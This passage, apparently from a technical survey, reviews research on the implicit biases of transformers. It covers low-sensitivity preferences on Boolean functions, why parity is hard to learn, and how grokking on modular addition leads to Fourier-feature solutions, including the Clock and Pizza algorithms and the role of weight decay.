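*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains both the threshold and the fading as a trade-off between fit and complexity. It describes a transformer's output as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor. Each predictor's weight increases with how well it fits the training data seen so far and decreases with its complexity. This description closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training without using the transformers' own weights.

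Suppose memorising saves 0.01 nats of loss per training sequence but takes 1,000 more nats to describe. It then overtakes generalising after 100,000 sequences. If doubling the number of chains doubles the extra complexity and halves the saving, the switch comes after 400,000. The account explains why generalisation comes first, why it fades, and why it lasts disproportionately longer with more tasks. The lengthening delay in the Markov experiments fits this account well.

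The lower threshold is harder to explain this way. Gibson and colleagues propose that it depends on which circuit predicts better early in training. That circuit gets more weight in the output, and therefore larger gradients, which suppresses the other circuit even if the other would eventually predict better. They tested this by weakening the gradient on previous-state attention, which slows the pair generaliser but leaves the network's computation unchanged. The threshold roughly doubled. The change made neither predictor more complex or worse at fitting the data, so a trade-off between complexity and fit alone doesn't predict the shift.

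Differences between random seeds also support the race explanation. Of 64 runs with K = 94 and the same distribution of chains, some found the pair generaliser early and others still hadn't found it after 50,000 steps. A second intervention, which gave the last feed-forward network the identity of the chain that produced the sequence, raised the threshold tenfold. This result does less to distinguish the explanations, because that information makes memorisation both faster and simpler.

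Complexity could be redefined to include how slowly gradient descent builds a circuit. The trade-off would then accommodate the shifted threshold, but researchers would have to measure complexity separately for each training procedure. The two accounts also differ for very large K. If evidence for memorising keeps accumulating while its complexity penalty stays fixed, the transformer should eventually memorise any finite number of chains. If storage is limited, generalisation could last indefinitely. Testing this directly would require very long training runs close to the upper threshold, where the loss is still falling slowly and a late switch is hard to rule out.

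## Boolean functions and the preference for low sensitivity

The trade-off between fit and complexity is hard to test when researchers disagree about how to measure complexity. It is easier to test on Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return a single bit, because they have a standard measure of complexity called sensitivity. A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of bits that change the output when flipped alone. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of the same length.

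One function of three bits returns the first bit. Another, majority, returns 1 if most of the bits are ones, and a third, parity, indicates whether the number of ones is even or odd.

| Function | Sensitivity on 000 and 111 | Sensitivity on the other six strings | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Parity | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On the input 110, for example, flipping either 1 changes the majority but flipping the 0 does not, while flipping any bit changes the parity. On strings of n bits, the average sensitivity is 1 for the first-bit function, grows like √n for majority, and equals n for parity. For 100 bits, the values are 1, about 8 and 100. A Boolean function picked at random has an average sensitivity of about n/2, because each flip changes its output half the time.

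Sensitivity also measures how many bits interact. If the bits are written as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, parity is the product of all the bits, and every Boolean function is a weighted sum of products of subsets of the bits. For example, majority on three bits is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). Average sensitivity is the sum of each squared weight times the number of bits in its product. For majority, this is 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. A function with low sensitivity therefore consists mostly of products of a few bits, similar to the low-order interactions in text that Rende and colleagues found transformers learn first.

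### Transformers against LSTMs

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, measured the sensitivity of transformers and LSTMs before and after training. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most untrained transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity on 20-bit strings. LSTMs were more sensitive, though less so than random Boolean functions. With the smaller initial weights used in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity, and transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs.

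They then trained both architectures on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. These labels follow no rule, so a model's outputs on other strings reveal its own tendencies. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, but among models that fitted every training label, the transformers had lower sensitivity.

Transformers and LSTMs differed more on sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the input bits. One task was to learn the parity of 4 bits out of 40 from 30,000 training examples, which required finding the right four bits among 91,390 possible sets. Transformers generalised well, while LSTMs fitted every training example but did little better than chance on new ones. On the parity of all 40 bits, however, LSTMs generalised easily and transformers struggled even to fit the training data.

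Transformers trained on the sparse parity task with 5% to 20% of the training labels flipped still reached perfect accuracy on clean test data. Their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, so they weren't fitting the wrong ones, although some began to after much longer training. In another test, on ten random functions that each depended on 5 of 50 input bits, with 10% of labels wrong, transformers generalised perfectly every time and LSTMs did poorly.

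The advantage of transformers over LSTMs has limits. With only 1,000 examples of the 4-bit parity, transformers overfitted in every run, and the researchers couldn't get good results with 5 relevant bits out of 100. The two architectures performed similarly on strings of varying length. On two sets of film reviews, transformers did not consistently end with lower sensitivity than LSTMs.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also say that the preference for low sensitivity doesn't directly explain transformers' success on sparse parities. It might discourage memorising, but it can't identify the four relevant bits, because all 91,390 candidate parities have a sensitivity of 4.

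### Why sensitive functions lie in sharp minima

In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes parity at every input length, but they couldn't reach such a solution by training. Transformers' trouble with parity therefore comes at least partly from training. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes this difficulty to the shape of the loss around sensitive solutions.

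The argument starts with attention, which averages over the tokens of the string. If a head spreads its attention over n bits, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n. When the output depends on a few bits, the head can avoid this dilution by attending only to those. But parity depends on all the bits, and flipping any one of them reverses its output.

The transformer therefore has to amplify the small change, which it can do with large weights or layer normalisation. Layer normalisation divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so a standard deviation of 0.01 makes differences 100 times as large. Hahn and Rofin prove that the weights or this amplification must keep growing with input length if a function's average sensitivity grows faster than about √(n log n). Parity meets this condition, but majority and the first bit do not.

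Large amplification makes the solution fragile, and the longer the string, the smaller the change in weights that destroys it. Suppose a single layer amplifies 100-fold for strings of 100 bits, so the entries of its vector have a standard deviation of 0.01. A small random change to the layer's weights might add an independent spread of 0.05, which would raise the standard deviation to about 0.051 and reduce the amplification to about 20. For strings of 10,000 bits, the layer would need a standard deviation of 0.0001, and the same change would reduce the amplification from 10,000 to about 20.

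Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance in a random direction. For outputs of 1 and −1, they prove that on long enough inputs even a tiny move produces a sharpness of at least about

average sensitivity / n

The full bound subtracts a term that is negligible for wide models, and it holds only when the width is more than 12 times the number of layers, as in most transformers. For parity the bound is close to 1, so a slightly disturbed solution is no better than a model that always outputs 0, which has a mean squared error of 1. For majority and the first bit, the bound tends to zero, so the theorem implies no such problem.

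The theorem concerns learnability because it doesn't restrict which functions a transformer can compute. Some weights do compute parity, but on long strings almost all nearby weights compute a much less sensitive function, so training has to find the parity weights almost exactly. This also explains why transformers that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones, since a small deviation from a general solution may have no effect at 20 bits but make the output wrong at 1,000.

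The theorem describes the loss landscape, not the path of training. To infer an implicit bias from it, Hahn and Rofin rely on other work suggesting that gradient descent tends towards flat minima. The proof also applies only in the limit of long inputs, and only to encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. Most language models are decoders, in which tokens attend only to earlier ones.

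Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, short enough for training to still succeed, and discarded the runs that didn't fit the function. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with string length. For majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In runs that learned 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero, then declined but did not disappear.

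Another experiment tested how transformers fill in missing data. The researchers drew random functions on 10 bits and trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The trained model then labelled all the strings, and the resulting functions were less sensitive than the originals, especially with the smallest training sets. New transformers trained on these functions ended in flatter minima than transformers trained on the originals. The models therefore tended towards functions with flatter minima, as the theory predicts, but this correlation doesn't establish that flatness guided the training.

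### How much of the weight space a function occupies

If small changes to the weights usually destroy sensitivity, a transformer with random weights should rarely compute a sensitive function. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove a result of this kind by counting the strings with sensitivity zero, where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Majority has exponentially many such strings, while parity has none. FIRST, the function that returns the first bit, also has none, because flipping that bit always changes the output.

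The theorem draws a transformer's weights uniformly from a bounded region, or from certain normal distributions. It also omits the small constant that layer normalisation usually includes to avoid dividing by zero. With probability 1, the resulting model has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length N, where D is the model's width and L its number of layers. A randomly initialised transformer therefore almost surely fails to compute FIRST on long enough inputs, even though FIRST has an average sensitivity of only 1. The same holds for parity and for the parity of any fixed number of bits. The theorem doesn't exclude majority, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights computing it fill a region of positive volume.

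Including the small constant weakens transformers further. If the output must also clear a fixed margin, any transformer with fixed weights fails on every non-constant function once the inputs are long enough.

Kövér and colleagues call functions such as FIRST "provably unlearnable", but their theorem is about random weights, and their trained transformers learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. They reconcile the two by noting that the theorem applies only to long enough inputs. It doesn't give the length at which failure begins. For a model with 12 layers and a width of 768, the formula gives about N²⁷ strings of sensitivity zero. At lengths below about 200, this is more than the total number of strings, so the bound can't hold. At any fixed length, the weights that compute FIRST can still occupy a positive volume.

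These results suggest a bias because most Boolean functions do not have low sensitivity. If they did, random weights would usually produce a low-sensitivity function by chance. Kövér and colleagues compare random transformers with a random Boolean function on strings of length N. In the random function, each string has sensitivity zero with probability 2^(−N), and there are 2^N strings, so the expected number of such strings is one. For large N, the chance of at least one is about 63%, compared with 100% for a random transformer, which also has many more of them. Average sensitivity is also evidence of a bias, since most Boolean functions have values near N/2, far above those of the random transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues measured.

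### Architecture or optimiser

The random-weight results involve no optimiser, so they show a bias of the architecture and the distribution of its initial weights. The distribution matters, since LSTMs had low sensitivity with practical initial weights but much higher sensitivity with large, uniformly distributed ones.

Gradient-based training led transformers and LSTMs to functions of different sensitivity, which again suggests that the difference comes from the architecture. Sensitivity rose during training in both. This rise could come from the optimiser, which may learn simple patterns first, or from the starting point, since a model that starts with low sensitivity has to increase it to fit random labels.

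Kövér and colleagues argue that the bias at initialisation strongly constrains the trained model. If training picked at random among the weights that fit the data, it would almost never reach a function that random weights almost never compute. This is the volume hypothesis, for which the evidence is mixed. A direct test would repeat Peleg and Hein's experiment with transformers on small Boolean tasks and compare the sensitivity of randomly drawn and trained models. Without such a test, the evidence that the architecture contributes to the bias is stronger than the evidence that the optimiser does.

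### When the simpler function is wrong

A preference for low sensitivity can help when labels are wrong, but Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) show in *Trapped by Simplicity* that it can hurt when inputs are wrong. They compute each label from a clean bit string, flip each bit with probability p, and train the model on the noisy string and the correct label. They then test it on clean strings.

The best predictor for noisy strings can differ from the true function. Suppose the label is 1 only when two bits are both 1, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.3. If the noisy string is 11, the chance that the clean string was also 11 is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 0 is the better guess. The best predictor therefore always outputs 0. It is wrong on 25% of noisy examples, while the true function is wrong on 25.5%. On clean examples, the true function makes no errors, while the constant predictor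 is still wrong 25% of the time.

In this example, noise makes the best predictor simpler, and Peters and colleagues prove that the same is true on average for random functions of many bits. At a flip rate of 20%, average sensitivity falls from 0.5n for the true function to about 0.34n for the best predictor on noisy inputs. Parity and majority over an odd number of bits are exceptions, because for them the true function is also the best predictor on noisy inputs.

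Transformers did well on those exceptions. On three sparse majority tasks with 2,000 noisy examples each, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned the parity of 4 bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs. Someone who tested only these popular functions might have concluded that transformers handle noisy inputs well in general.

On 3,200 random sparse functions, however, transformers typically failed on clean strings when the true function differed from the best predictor for noisy data. They came close to the lowest possible error on noisy data, so they had learned the task they were trained on. The wrong function often had a clearly lower loss than the true one, so this result can be explained without an implicit bias.

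To separate the two causes, Peters and colleagues looked for a function whose noisy error is almost equal to that of the simpler alternative. They chose one that outputs 1 when exactly three or four of the eight bits it depends on are ones, with a flip rate of 20%. The values in the table follow from that definition.

| | True function | Best predictor for noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ones for which it outputs 1 | 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
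| Average sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Error on noisy inputs | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| Error on clean inputs | 0% | 10.9% |

Neither the transformers nor the LSTMs found the true function. The transformers approached the simpler one, and the LSTMs memorised the training data. The transformers' failure is therefore not evidence that an architecture with a weaker simplicity bias would succeed.

Peters and colleagues then added a term to the loss that penalises low sensitivity. The paper's abstract describes a penalty on high sensitivity, but the term used in the experiment has the opposite sign. With this term, transformers could learn the true function, but only for a narrow range of strengths, and finding the right strength may be impractical without clean data. The term usually failed on the majority function over 4 of 30 bits at a flip rate of 32%, where the wrong function has a much lower noisy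 error.

The experiment reduces the role of the loss but doesn't remove it, because the simpler function is still 0.4 percentage points better on noisy data. The noise is also high and independent for each bit. At flip rates below about 10%, the true function was usually also the best predictor on noisy data, so the trap may be rare in cleaner data.

### Noisy parity in transformers and MLPs

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares transformers with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain feed-forward networks without attention. Each input contains one or more blocks of d bits. In each block, the parity of a hidden half of the bits matches the label with a chosen probability. Raising d makes a block harder to learn, and lowering the probability makes the block a less reliable predictor of the label.

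Transformers learned better than MLPs from unreliable blocks and were less prone to overfitting. But they struggled with long blocks, even when those blocks predicted the label well and training data were plentiful. MLPs showed the opposite pattern and improved steadily with more data. Paren attributes the difference to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers.

More data could make transformers worse when the number of training steps was fixed. In one comparison, a transformer trained for 10,000 steps on 8,000 examples did better than a wider one trained for 20,000 steps on 240,000 examples. At 256 examples per step, the first model trained on each example about 320 times and the second about 21 times. On the large training sets, training accuracy also stayed low, so the models were learning slowly rather than overfitting. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data,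 larger training sets let transformers learn longer blocks but still slowed learning on blocks the models had only partly learned.

The transformers and MLPs differed in more than architecture. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and a third of the learning rate. They were also trained with weight decay and dropout, which the MLPs lacked, and this explicit regularisation can itself reduce overfitting to noise. Paren didn't match parameter counts because doing so would not match compute or memory, and instead chose sizes at which neither model would trivially succeed or fail.

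### Learning parity in steps

Transformers can learn parity if they can compute it in steps, each of which compares two bits. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) proves that gradient descent can learn such a comparison in a task called even pairs. The model reads a string of a's and b's and decides whether the pairs "ab" and "ba" occur an even number of times in total. In "aabba", each occurs once, so the answer is yes.

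Each such pair marks a switch from one letter to the other, and an even number of switches returns to the starting letter. The task is therefore the same as checking whether the first and last letters match. Its sensitivity is 2 for every string of two or more letters.

The model has one attention layer followed by a linear layer, with separate embeddings for each letter at each position. The query comes from the last letter. If attention were uniform, the linear layer would add up separate contributions from each position, and no such sum can determine whether two letters match. So the attention weight on the first letter has to depend on the last letter.

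All weights start at zero, and the training data include every string up to a maximum length. In the first step, strings of two or more letters have no net effect on the linear layer, because at each position every letter occurs equally often with positive and negative labels. One-letter strings are always labeled positive, so the linear layer begins to treat a letter in first position as evidence for "even". Attention can then reduce the loss by giving the first letter more weight when it matches the last letter and less when it doesn't.

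Huang and colleagues prove that training has two phases. In the first, attention and the linear layer both grow rapidly until a linear rule can separate the attention outputs of positive and negative strings. In the second, attention hardly changes, and the linear layer behaves like the logistic regression of Soudry and colleagues, turning towards the max-margin direction for those outputs. The proof relies on a higher learning rate for attention in the early steps, which Huang and colleagues compare to Adam's behaviour.

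For strings of two or more letters, even pairs is a parity of two bits, and random transformers almost surely fail to compute such a function on long inputs. Gradient descent can learn it here, although the model is simpler than the theorem's and the strings have a maximum length. A function's rarity among random weights therefore doesn't by itself prevent training from finding it.

Repeated comparisons can compute the parity of a whole string. Suppose a model compares the first letter with the last, appends "a" if they match and "b" if they don't, and then deletes the first letter. Starting from "abbb", it appends b, then a, then b. These three comparisons cover all four letters, and the final b means the number of b's is odd. Huang and colleagues show that a transformer trained only on even pairs can solve parity this way by feeding its own outputs back in.

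They also prove that a one-layer transformer can learn parity directly if it is trained on the correct intermediate results. In this form of chain-of-thought training, the model learns to write out its steps before the answer. They add the even-pairs loss to keep training stable.

Hahn and Rofin's theory explains why the steps help. If a model writes down the parity of the first i bits at step i, each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit. Its sensitivity is therefore 2 instead of n, and the theorem no longer implies a sharp minimum. In their experiments, a transformer trained to write these intermediate results had low sharpness even on strings of about 300 bits. However, the number of steps grows with the length of the string, and the training data must contain the intermediate results as well as the answers.

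## Modular addition, from a memorised table to Fourier features

The parity of two bits is their sum modulo 2. Modular addition extends this to a larger modulus p. The model receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. Each number is a separate token with its own embedding, so the input contains no information about which numbers are consecutive.

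Researchers train a model on some of the p² entries in the addition table and test it on the rest. A model can fit the training entries by storing each one, but it then has no basis for answering the others. It can also represent the numbers as waves and compute the sum from those, which works for the whole table. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that only these two kinds of solution matter for the loss in this task.

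### Adding on a circle

Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Then 5 lies at an angle of 257 degrees and 4 at 206 degrees. The angles add up to 463 degrees, which is a full turn plus 103 degrees, the position of 2. The wave solution gives each possible answer c a score that depends on how far c is from this position:

score of c = mean of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the frequencies k in use

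At frequency k, consecutive numbers lie k places apart on the circle. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 with p = 7.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.167 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.167 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.167 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer ranks first but scores only 0.377 above its neighbours. With all three frequencies, it scores 1.167 above every wrong answer, because an answer that is close on one circle is far on another. Frequencies 4 to 6 would add nothing, since they give the same cosines as 3, 2 and 1. Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is larger. With p = 113, frequency 1 alone separates the right answer from its neighbours by only 0.0015.

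The cosines and sines of the inputs are called Fourier features, after the mathematical method of splitting a pattern into waves.

### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on tasks like this one could fit the whole training set early but still fail on unseen inputs for a long time before test accuracy rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

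In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a transformer computes. They trained a one-layer model on 30% of the table for p = 113, about 3,800 pairs, using AdamW with strong weight decay. The model soon fitted every training pair, but its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

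The trained model used 5 of the 56 available frequencies. Its embeddings contained the cosine and sine of each number at those frequencies. The attention and feed-forward layers combined them using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), where w = 2πk/p

and a similar one for the sine. The output weights then produced the cosine scores described above. Removing the five frequencies reduced the model to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the model's logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the test loss fell by about four fifths.

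They also measured the loss at earlier checkpoints, once with only the five frequencies kept and once with only those five removed. Both measures changed smoothly before test accuracy jumped. The model first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the Fourier circuit while its test accuracy was still low. In a final phase, which they call cleanup, weight decay removed the memorised part and test accuracy rose. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes this timing to interference from the memorised part, which adds noise to the Fourier circuit's scores until cleanup.

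### The Clock and the Pizza

A transformer can compute the Fourier solution in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives tokens fixed weights regardless of their content. The model with ordinary attention learned the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, while the model with constant attention learned a different method, the Pizza.

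The Clock has to multiply the cosines and sines of the two numbers. Attention helps because it multiplies value vectors by weights that depend on the tokens. With constant attention, the model can only average the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle. The Pizza computes the sum from the direction of that midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

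If the two points lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is near the centre of the circle, where its direction is hard to determine. The Pizza's scores therefore include a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

With p = 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2. At frequency 1, the extra factor is 0.90 for the first pair and 0.22 for the second, so the right answer leads its neighbours by 0.34 for the first pair but only 0.08 for the second. At frequency 2, the factor for 6 + 3 is 0.90. A model that uses several frequencies can therefore answer pairs for which one frequency gives only a small lead.

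Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in the trained embeddings. The constant-attention model reached 32.8% accuracy with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the ordinary model reached 100% with three. For single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention model's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

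Attention strength and model width both affected which algorithm training reached, and the switch between algorithms was sharp. Some models ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others learned non-circular representations.

### The margin of the Fourier solution

Training may abandon the lookup table because the Fourier solution has a larger margin. Morwani and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that the Fourier solution has the largest possible margin in an MLP with one hidden layer when the size of the weights is measured with a particular norm. The difference between the Clock and the Pizza doesn't explain the change, because both generalise.

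This norm, written ℓ2,3, is the cube root of the sum of the cubed lengths of the hidden units' weight vectors. If a network squares the input to each hidden unit, doubling all of a unit's weights multiplies its output by eight, so the cubed length grows in proportion to the output. In such a network, a limit on the norm limits the total output, which the network can divide among units and frequencies without increasing the norm.

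In the simplified example with p = 7, putting the whole budget on one frequency gives the right answer a lead of 0.377 over the highest-scoring wrong answer, and dividing it equally among three gives a lead of 1.167. No division can do better, because the cosines of all seven answers sum to zero at each frequency. If the right answer scores 1, the six wrong answers therefore average −1/6, and at least one of them scores −1/6 or higher. An equal division gives every wrong answer exactly −1/6.

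The argument therefore predicts that a network will use every frequency. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that one-layer MLPs do this, but that one-layer transformers use far fewer frequencies. The theorem doesn't explain why a transformer would use only five.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also note in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that the ℓ2,3 norm is non-standard. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights instead. Replacing one unit with eight units of half the size doubles that sum but leaves the output and the ℓ2,3 norm unchanged.

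*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the margin analysis of MLPs to sums of more than two numbers. In its experiments, a one-layer transformer trained to add four numbers modulo 31 also learned Fourier features. Grokking became less pronounced as the number of inputs increased from two to five.

### An early bias and a late bias

A large margin may explain which solution training eventually reaches, but not why the model memorises before it generalises. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu and colleagues (2023) attribute this delay in generalisation to a change in the implicit bias during training. They prove that grokking occurs in several settings with large initial weights and small weight decay.

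When the initial weights are large, a small relative change is enough to fit the training data, so the first solution stays close to the random starting point and tends to overfit. Once the training loss is low, the gradients become small and weight decay gradually shrinks the weights. The model can then keep fitting the data only if it achieves a large enough margin with smaller weights, which favours the solution that generalises.

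The delay depends on how quickly the weights shrink. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so weight decay reduced every weight by 0.1% per step. A weight that received no gradient would halve in about 690 steps, or about 6,900 with a tenth of the weight decay.

In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, grokking didn't occur without explicit regularisation. Lyu and colleagues argue that margin maximisation or a drift towards flatter solutions can also produce the late bias, although the transition may then be less sharp. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, cites earlier work by Gromov in which ReLU MLPs learned periodic weights under plain gradient descent with no regularisation. Periodic features therefore don't always require weight decay, even if it often determines when they replace the memorised solution.

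### How weight decay prunes frequencies

He et al. tracked this process in an MLP with one hidden layer of 512 units, using p = 23, which allows 11 frequencies. Each unit's random initial weights contain a mixture of all 11, but by the end of training each unit has a single frequency.

The frequencies within a unit compete because each one's amplitude grows faster as it gets larger, much like the directions in the linear-attention model of Zhang and colleagues. The frequency that comes to dominate tends to be one that starts large and whose input and output waves are already well aligned. A proof by He and colleagues establishes this for gradient flow from very small initial weights, with squaring in place of ReLU. Different frequencies dominate in different units, so the network retains all 11.

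They then trained the network on 75% of the table with weight decay and observed three stages:

1. The loss dominates. The weights grow, and each unit combines its frequencies in a way that fits the training pairs. The network adds the embeddings of its two inputs before processing them, so once it has memorised 5 + 4 it also answers 4 + 5. It fails on pairs it hasn't seen in either order.
2. The strongest frequency in each unit keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and the test loss drops sharply.
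3. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly brings test accuracy close to 100%.

Weight decay therefore selects frequencies within each unit, and doesn't reduce the number that the whole network uses.

Like the Pizza, the finished network has difficulty with inputs that lie far apart on a circle. Calculations by He and colleagues show that the scores of a network with squared activations have false peaks at 2a and 2b, even when it uses every frequency equally. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer is 2 and the false peaks are at 3 and 1. The false peaks rise only half as far above the scores of the remaining answers as the true peak does, so the network still chooses correctly.

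Another experiment supports the comparison with the Pizza algorithm. The researchers trained a network with ReLU, then replaced ReLU with the absolute value, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they removed the activation function instead, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance with 23 possible answers.

### Few frequencies in transformers, more in MLPs

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, reports the same difference between architectures for p = 29. An MLP used all 14 frequencies, while a one-layer transformer used two in the run Lin analysed. Which frequencies the transformer used depended on the random seed.

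In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) measured how strongly trained embeddings concentrate on a few frequencies, using p = 97. The five strongest frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the energy (the total squared size of the waves) in a one-layer transformer and about 75% in two MLPs. Manir and Rupa suggest that attention favours sparse frequencies.

The comparison can't establish that, because it used one run per model and the models also differed in optimiser and weight decay. One of the transformer's five frequencies was zero, which is a constant rather than a wave. The MLPs also used the frequencies very unequally, since equal use would put only about 10% of the energy in five of the 48. The MLPs had several layers and learned embeddings, so the results for networks with one hidden layer may not apply to them.

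Manir and Rupa's experiments give clearer evidence about weight decay. The table shows some of the values they tested, with three runs for each. The delay is the number of steps between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy.

| Model and optimiser | Weight decay | Result | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, SGD | 0.00001 | Memorised but never generalised | – |
| MLP, SGD | 0.0001 | All runs generalised | 220,000 |
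| MLP, SGD | 0.001 | All runs generalised | 25,000 |
| MLP, SGD | 0.002 | Didn't fit the training set | – |
| Transformer, AdamW | 0.01 | Memorised but never generalised | – |
| Transformer, AdamW | 0.1 | All runs generalised | 203,000 |
| Transformer, AdamW | 1 | All runs generalised | 44,000 |
| Transformer, AdamW | 5 | All runs generalised | 24,000 |

"Never" here means not within 400,000 steps. The two optimisers apply weight decay differently, so the values aren't comparable between the models. The transformer's results varied widely. In a separate comparison with five runs, its mean delay at a weight decay of 5 was 51,000 steps, so the apparent advantage over 1 may be chance. For the MLP, however, the usable range of weight decay was narrow, and doubling the best value prevented it from learning even the training pairs.

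### Structure before test accuracy rises

If the Fourier circuit forms before cleanup, some of it should already be present in a model that still fails on held-out pairs. Swaroop tested this in ReLU MLPs with one hidden layer, trained on 30% of the table for p = 97. When the networks first reached 99% training accuracy, they answered almost none of the held-out pairs correctly.

Swaroop then extracted the main frequency of each hidden unit and the phase (sideways shift) of each of its waves. In the units with clear waves, the phase of the output weights was the sum of the two input phases, as the Fourier solution requires. Swaroop built a new network from ideal waves of equal height with the extracted frequencies and phases. On average, it answered 85% of the held-out pairs correctly. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, so the higher accuracy must have come from information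 in the trained weights.

The reconstruction itself also contributes to the solution by discarding every weaker frequency and making all units equally strong. When Swaroop kept the heights and offsets that the networks had learned, accuracy was much lower. The memorising network therefore had useful frequencies and phases, but its units weren't yet balanced. The gap between the trained and reconstructed networks was even larger when 30% of the training labels were corrupted. The final networks then scored 0.4% on held-out pairs, and the reconstructed ones scored 95.8%.

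The ideal input waves in these tests were square waves, which switch between two values. ReLU networks learned weights close to this shape, while the embeddings in Nanda and colleagues' transformers were smooth cosines and sines.

Lin found a more gradual development in an MLP with squared activations. Lin used the network's gradients to identify the patterns in the data that its weights responded to most strongly. These patterns became more aligned with the waves of a + b throughout training, and did so fastest near the point where test accuracy began to climb. Lin's measure and network differ from Swaroop's, so the two results don't establish a single time when the circuit forms. Both are inconsistent with the network discovering the Fourier solution all at once.

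### Removing the delay

If large weights and activations allow the model to memorise, limiting them should shorten the delay. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, fixed the length of the vectors passed between a transformer's stages at 1, normalised the output weights and bounded the logits. With these changes, the model could no longer lower its loss by making its activations larger.

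With p = 113 and 30% of the table for training, standard transformers needed about 54,000 passes through the data to generalise, while the modified ones needed about 2,500. Training and test accuracy rose together in the modified transformers, which did equally well without weight decay and still used Fourier features. Normalising only the output weights didn't remove the delay in generalisation.

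Some of the improvement depends on the learning rate. With a rate six times as high, the standard transformers needed 7,800 passes instead of 54,000. The architecture still made a large difference, since the modified transformers without weight decay needed only 820.

In a separate experiment, Yildirim left the vectors unrestricted and gave each of the three input tokens a fixed attention weight of one third. All ten runs generalised without the usual delay. Yildirim suggests that ordinary attention lets a model memorise individual pairs, and describes the Pizza as a solution that relies heavily on memorisation. That description doesn't fit the Pizza that Zhong and colleagues found, which applies one formula to every pair. They also found it in a transformer with constant attention, so Yildirim's fast-learning models may well have used it.

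Fixing the length of the vectors also removed most of the delay in modular multiplication, which has a similar structure to addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer multiplies by adding discrete logarithms, the exponents that produce each number from a fixed base. For example, modulo 7 with base 3, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴. The exponents add up to 9, which is equivalent to 3 because powers of 3 repeat every six steps. The answer is therefore 3³, or 6, which is the remainder when 5 × 4 is divided by 7. Earlier analyses found a dense mixture of frequencies in these models because they ordered the numbers by size, but only a few clear frequencies appear when the numbers are ordered by their logarithms.

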